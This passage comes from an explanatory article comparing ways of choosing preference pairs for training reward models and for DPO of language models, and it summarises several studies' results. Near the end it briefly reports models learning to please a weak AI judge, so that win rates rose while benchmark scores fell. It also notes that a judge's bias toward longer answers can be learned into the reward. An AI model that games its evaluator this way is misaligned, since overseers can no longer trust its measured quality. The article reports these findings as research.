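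The case for a narrower target is therefore strongest when the available questions differ from the later decisions and the designer can say how. A designer who can't say how can compromise by drawing EPIG's target questions from the same pool as the candidates. The learner then favours information that bears on many of the available comparisons over information about a few unusual ones. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG still performed strongly in tests on handwritten digits, even with this crude choice of target.

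## Do these scores save labels when training reward models for language models?

Training a reward model for a language model can take tens of thousands of comparisons, so saving even a third of them would be worthwhile. The evidence that EIG can do this is mixed. In the most direct test on human answers, plain EIG did no better than random selection on the main dataset, but combining it with a rule that favours varied prompts reduced the number of labels needed by a third. Other studies have found bigger gains or none, though most used scores other than EIG.

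### What changes with a large network

The reward is now a neural network, and w is the list of its parameters. A bell-curve posterior over 7 billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the learner has to approximate. It can train an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It can treat every layer except the last as fixed, which makes the reward linear again. Or it can let the parameters vary only along a few hundred directions and track a bell curve over that subspace.

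These shortcuts make the scores less reliable. Ensembles, for example, are usually small. Zhou and Biyik used five networks, a common choice. When the networks disagree only slightly, EIG depends on the variance of their predictions. If those predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five of them would have a standard error of about 71% of the true variance, compared with 14% for a hundred. The highest scores are then especially likely to be high by chance.

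People's answers are also noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators typically agree on 60–75% of such comparisons. If the annotators had the same values and erred equally often on every pair, each would give the wrong answer 15–28% of the time, and a label could provide at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits of information. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in values, which a single reward function can't represent.

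### Why plain EIG did not help

In 2022, Gleave and Irving used BALD to choose comparisons, with an ensemble of language models trained in full. According to Melo and colleagues, this did no better than random selection. Melo and colleagues suspected that the learner was selecting the same prompts too often, and tested this with an ensemble of small networks on top of a 7-billion-parameter model.

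Their data were Reddit posts, each with pairs of summaries that people had compared. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts. The learner chose 320 comparisons at a time for 75 rounds, and the team measured how much probability the resulting model gave to people's answers on a separate test set. BALD again did no better than random selection. About 30% of the comparisons in a typical BALD batch repeated a post already in the batch.

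Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety to each comparison's EIG:

score = EIG + 0.01 × [ log D − ψ(n + 1) ]

D measures how isolated the prompt is, using the distance to its 13th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, and n is the number of prompts within that distance that the learner has already selected. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so each selected neighbour lowers the bracket by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. While filling a batch, the learner only has to update n, which takes much less computation than a joint EIG.

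BAL-PM reached the same accuracy as random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit posts. It needed 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the learner never trained on. Plain BALD also beat random selection on the news articles, though by less than BAL-PM once the learner had more data. Removing either part of the score made BAL-PM worse.

The team also tried replacing EIG with predicted-answer entropy while keeping the reward for variety, and this did much worse, as we would expect when answers are noisy. Many earlier tests of this problem used simulated answers, but this one used human answers about real text.

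The savings would be smaller for a project that started with no labels, because every method in the test could also use 33,083 labelled validation comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune its settings. That is more than the roughly 24,000 labels the learner collected for training. Melo and colleagues also warn that their reward for variety may favour nonsensical prompts if these are unlike one another.

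### Using the last layer

The last-layer shortcut leads to D-optimal design, a relative of EIG. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the learner chose from 22,500 pairs built from 500 prompts with ten responses each, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. They then measured how well the learner's reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

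D-optimal design did better than the other six methods, including predicted-answer entropy and BatchBALD, and varied less between runs. Both results held whether or not it counted the information from earlier labels. This is surprising because D-optimal design uses a cruder approximation to the posterior. Shen and colleagues suggest that fixing the earlier layers makes the score more stable, because a fully Bayesian network must also represent its uncertainty about those layers.

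They also tried comparing responses to *different* prompts, which expands the pool to about 25 million comparisons. In most cases, this improved every method, and predicted-answer entropy gained the most. But these labels came from a reward model, and people may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a recipe.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to predict the winner of every pair instead of learning w as a whole. Its simpler rule picks the pair with the highest value of

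half-width of the confidence interval for the gap − size of the estimated gap

If the interval runs from 1 to 5, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, which is negative because the interval already shows which option is better. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.7, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. EIG ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. With β = 1, and treating each half-width as two standard deviations, EIG is about 0.04 bits for the first pair and about 0.01 bits for the second. An answer on the first pair would give more information about the size of the gap, which this rule does not take into account.

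The paper proves that ignoring it can save many labels. Suppose there are d separate weights, each pair depends on just one of them, and all the gaps are 1 except for one small gap, ε. A rule that only narrows the widest interval needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², because it measures every weight to the same precision. The new rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 1,000 and 110, before constants and logarithmic factors. However, the new rule will use a great many labels on a known near-tie to find out which option is very slightly better. The theory also assumes no exact ties.

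This rule outperformed the alternatives, including random selection, on human judgements of chatbot answers. The paper also tested the learned reward models on 1,000 new prompts by having each model pick the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models rated the new method's picks higher on average at every label budget. However, the advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

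In an artificial test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the nearest-tie rule did much worse than random selection. The hard pairs all gave evidence about nearly the same combination of weights. The rule did poorly because it concentrated on these pairs and left many of the easy ones unresolved.

### Choosing pairs to train the language model itself

Many developers now train the language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. This gives each response an implicit reward, which depends on how much its probability has changed since training began.

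Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed an early way to choose pairs for DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method combines two scores, favoring prompts on which the language model's responses have high entropy and pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. Neither score is EIG, because a model's responses to a prompt can vary widely even when there is little uncertainty about which ones people prefer, and a pair with a large estimated gap may be one where the preferred response is already clear.

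*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination against random selection. The team trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. During training, each model wrote several responses to each prompt, the selection rule picked pairs of responses, and another AI model judged each pair. The team then measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model, and whether its scores on seven general benchmarks had changed.

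The chosen pairs gave no consistent advantage in win rate. With a strong reward model as the judge, one of the language models won about 50–60% of the time whether it was trained on chosen or random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it did worse when trained on the chosen pairs. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as a round with random pairs. At that rate, a selection rule that needed a third fewer rounds would save money only if the labels for each round cost more than about 37 times as much as the computing for a round with random pairs. Expert annotators might cost that much, but AI judges usually wouldn't.

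Selection did help preserve general abilities. When the team trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random pairs sometimes caused those abilities to collapse. The model's average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, though results varied widely between runs. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. Oh and colleagues say in their abstract that selection fails to prevent such collapses, but these results suggest that it sometimes can. The effect was much smaller for two of the other models.

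### When clear-cut pairs teach more

In a much larger test, choosing which pairs to compare brought large gains, but choosing them to gain information did not. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the learner chose two of the 30 answers, and an AI judge decided which was better. An ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was.

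The team used each resulting set of comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO. The next table shows how much each model gained on benchmarks, where a perfect score is 1. The team treats differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain of language model | Gain of reward model |
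|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, the rule closest to EIG, was worse than random selection for the language model and about equal to it for the reward model. The rules that select pairs with large gaps did much better. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about a third fewer labels, since about 40,000 chosen pairs matched a full dataset without active selection.

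Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong answers give DPO a weak and noisy training signal because the model has little difference to learn from. DeltaQwen supports this explanation. It always treats the larger model's answer as the better one, so it uses no labels and gains no information about anyone's preferences. Yet it produced the best language model in the table and by far the worst reward model. A pair can therefore be useful for DPO because of its text, even if nobody needs to label it.

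InfoMax is also a poor stand-in for EIG. It adds up the uncertainty about the two answers' rewards, although a comparison depends only on the difference between those rewards. Suppose every network gives answer A a reward exactly 1 higher than answer B's, but the networks disagree widely about the rewards themselves. The EIG is zero, because every network predicts the same choice probabilities, yet the InfoMax score is high. Comparing answers to the same prompt can never resolve that disagreement, so the learner could keep choosing such pairs.

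DeltaUCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each pair's estimated gap, so a pair with an estimated gap of 0 and an allowance of 4 scores as highly as one with a known gap of 4. It can therefore pick uncertain pairs as well as known clear-cut ones, and some of its success with reward models may come from the uncertain pairs.

### Designing comparisons for the final model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a score from the quality of the final language model. Theirs is another relative of EIG, because it uses Fisher information, but it gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's behaviour. They prove that, with enough labels, the expected shortfall from the best possible model is roughly proportional to

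(1/n) × trace( I × Σ⁻¹ )

where n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each combination of parameters, and I measures how much an error in each combination would change the model's responses. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Suppose there are two parameters, an error in the first matters nine times as much as an equal error in the second, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a share s of the labels goes to the first parameter, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). D-optimal design doesn't account for the difference in importance, so it splits the labels evenly, which gives a trace of 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the first parameter and gives a trace of 16, so it needs 20% fewer labels than the even split to reach the same trace.

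The learner chooses all its pairs before seeing any answers, which suits projects that send out a whole dataset for labelling at once. It has to use the starting model's parameters in place of the unknown best ones. The formula also leaves out how predictable each answer is, but this makes no difference at the start of DPO, because the implicit reward of every response is then zero and the model predicts 50–50 for every pair.

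Han and colleagues tested the method on two language models. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 labels, using a sentiment classifier to measure how positive the reviews were. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on half or 60% of the 160,800 human comparisons in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, the chosen pairs produced better models than the same number of arbitrary pairs. For the film reviews, one of the baselines was the first 175 comparisons in the pool, which is less convincing than an average over many random selections. They did not compare their method with EIG or D-optimal design on either language model.

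### Explaining the conflicting results

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict each other:

| Study | Score | Relation to EIG | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | BALD | EIG itself | People | Equal to random on Reddit posts, better on news |
| Melo and colleagues | BAL-PM | EIG plus variety | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels than random |
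| Shen and colleagues | D-optimal | Relative | Reward model | Better than six other methods |
| *Towards Optimality* | Uncertainty about the winner | Different principle | People | More accurate than random |
| Melikidze and colleagues | InfoMax | Loose relative | AI judge | Equal to random for reward models, worse for DPO |
| Melikidze and colleagues | DeltaUCB | Different principle | AI judge | Better than random for both |
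| Oh and colleagues | Response entropy, then largest gap | Different principle | AI judges | No consistent gain in win rate |
| Han and colleagues | Fisher information for the final model | Relative | Classifier, people | Better than arbitrary pairs |

One possible explanation for the failures is that large networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Zhou and Biyik provide some evidence about this from robot control. Their method, PreferenceEKF, trains a small network on a few comparisons, records how its parameters change, and uses those changes to find 200 combinations of parameters over which to track uncertainty. They compared this with four other ways of representing uncertainty, on 12 tasks with mostly simulated answers. EIG was the only score that did at least as well as random selection with all five representations. Predicted-answer entropy and ensemble disagreement each did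 worse with at least one.

So the choice of score matters as well as the quality of the posterior. Melo and colleagues' results also suggest this, because BALD and BAL-PM used the same kind of ensemble but only BAL-PM beat random selection on the Reddit posts. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates must have helped somewhat, since BAL-PM did worse without them. Repeated prompts therefore explain BALD's failure in that test better than bad uncertainty estimates alone.

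Oh and colleagues instead suggest modern language models already know so much that almost any comparisons will do. They didn't test this separately, for example by repeating the experiment with weaker versions of the same model. Melo and colleagues' results also count against this explanation, at least for reward models. When they repeated their test with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the larger models made the reward model more accurate without reducing the benefit of BAL-PM, which still needed 31–33% fewer labels than random selection.

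The choice of metric explains another part of the conflict. The fairest test of EIG is how well the learned reward predicts further answers, and BAL-PM did well on that test. DPO benchmarks also depend on which responses the language model trains on, as the success of DeltaQwen shows. Even when a learner trains a reward model first, better predictions may not lead to better behaviour. In Zhou and Biyik's robot tasks, PreferenceEKF usually predicted answers better than the other methods, but the robots performed about equally well with any of the learned rewards.

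Win rates can mislead too. With a weak judge, some of Oh and colleagues' models won more than 90% of their comparisons while their benchmark scores dropped by over 10 points. The models had learned to produce answers the judge favored. A selection rule that sped up this learning would seem to save labels while making the model worse.

How much a selection rule can improve on random selection also depends on the pool of candidates. Melo and colleagues' pool had more than six comparisons per post, so a rule that avoided repeats had an obvious advantage. Random selection would waste fewer labels in a pool with one pair per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different quality, so their pool contained many pairs with a large gap in quality. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a single model wrote all the responses, so choosing pairs well may have made less difference.

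None of these scores accounts for systematic bias in AI judges. EIG assumes independent errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. But if a judge consistently prefers longer responses, its errors favor length and don't cancel out. The learner will treat the preference for length as part of the reward, and may use labels to measure it precisely.
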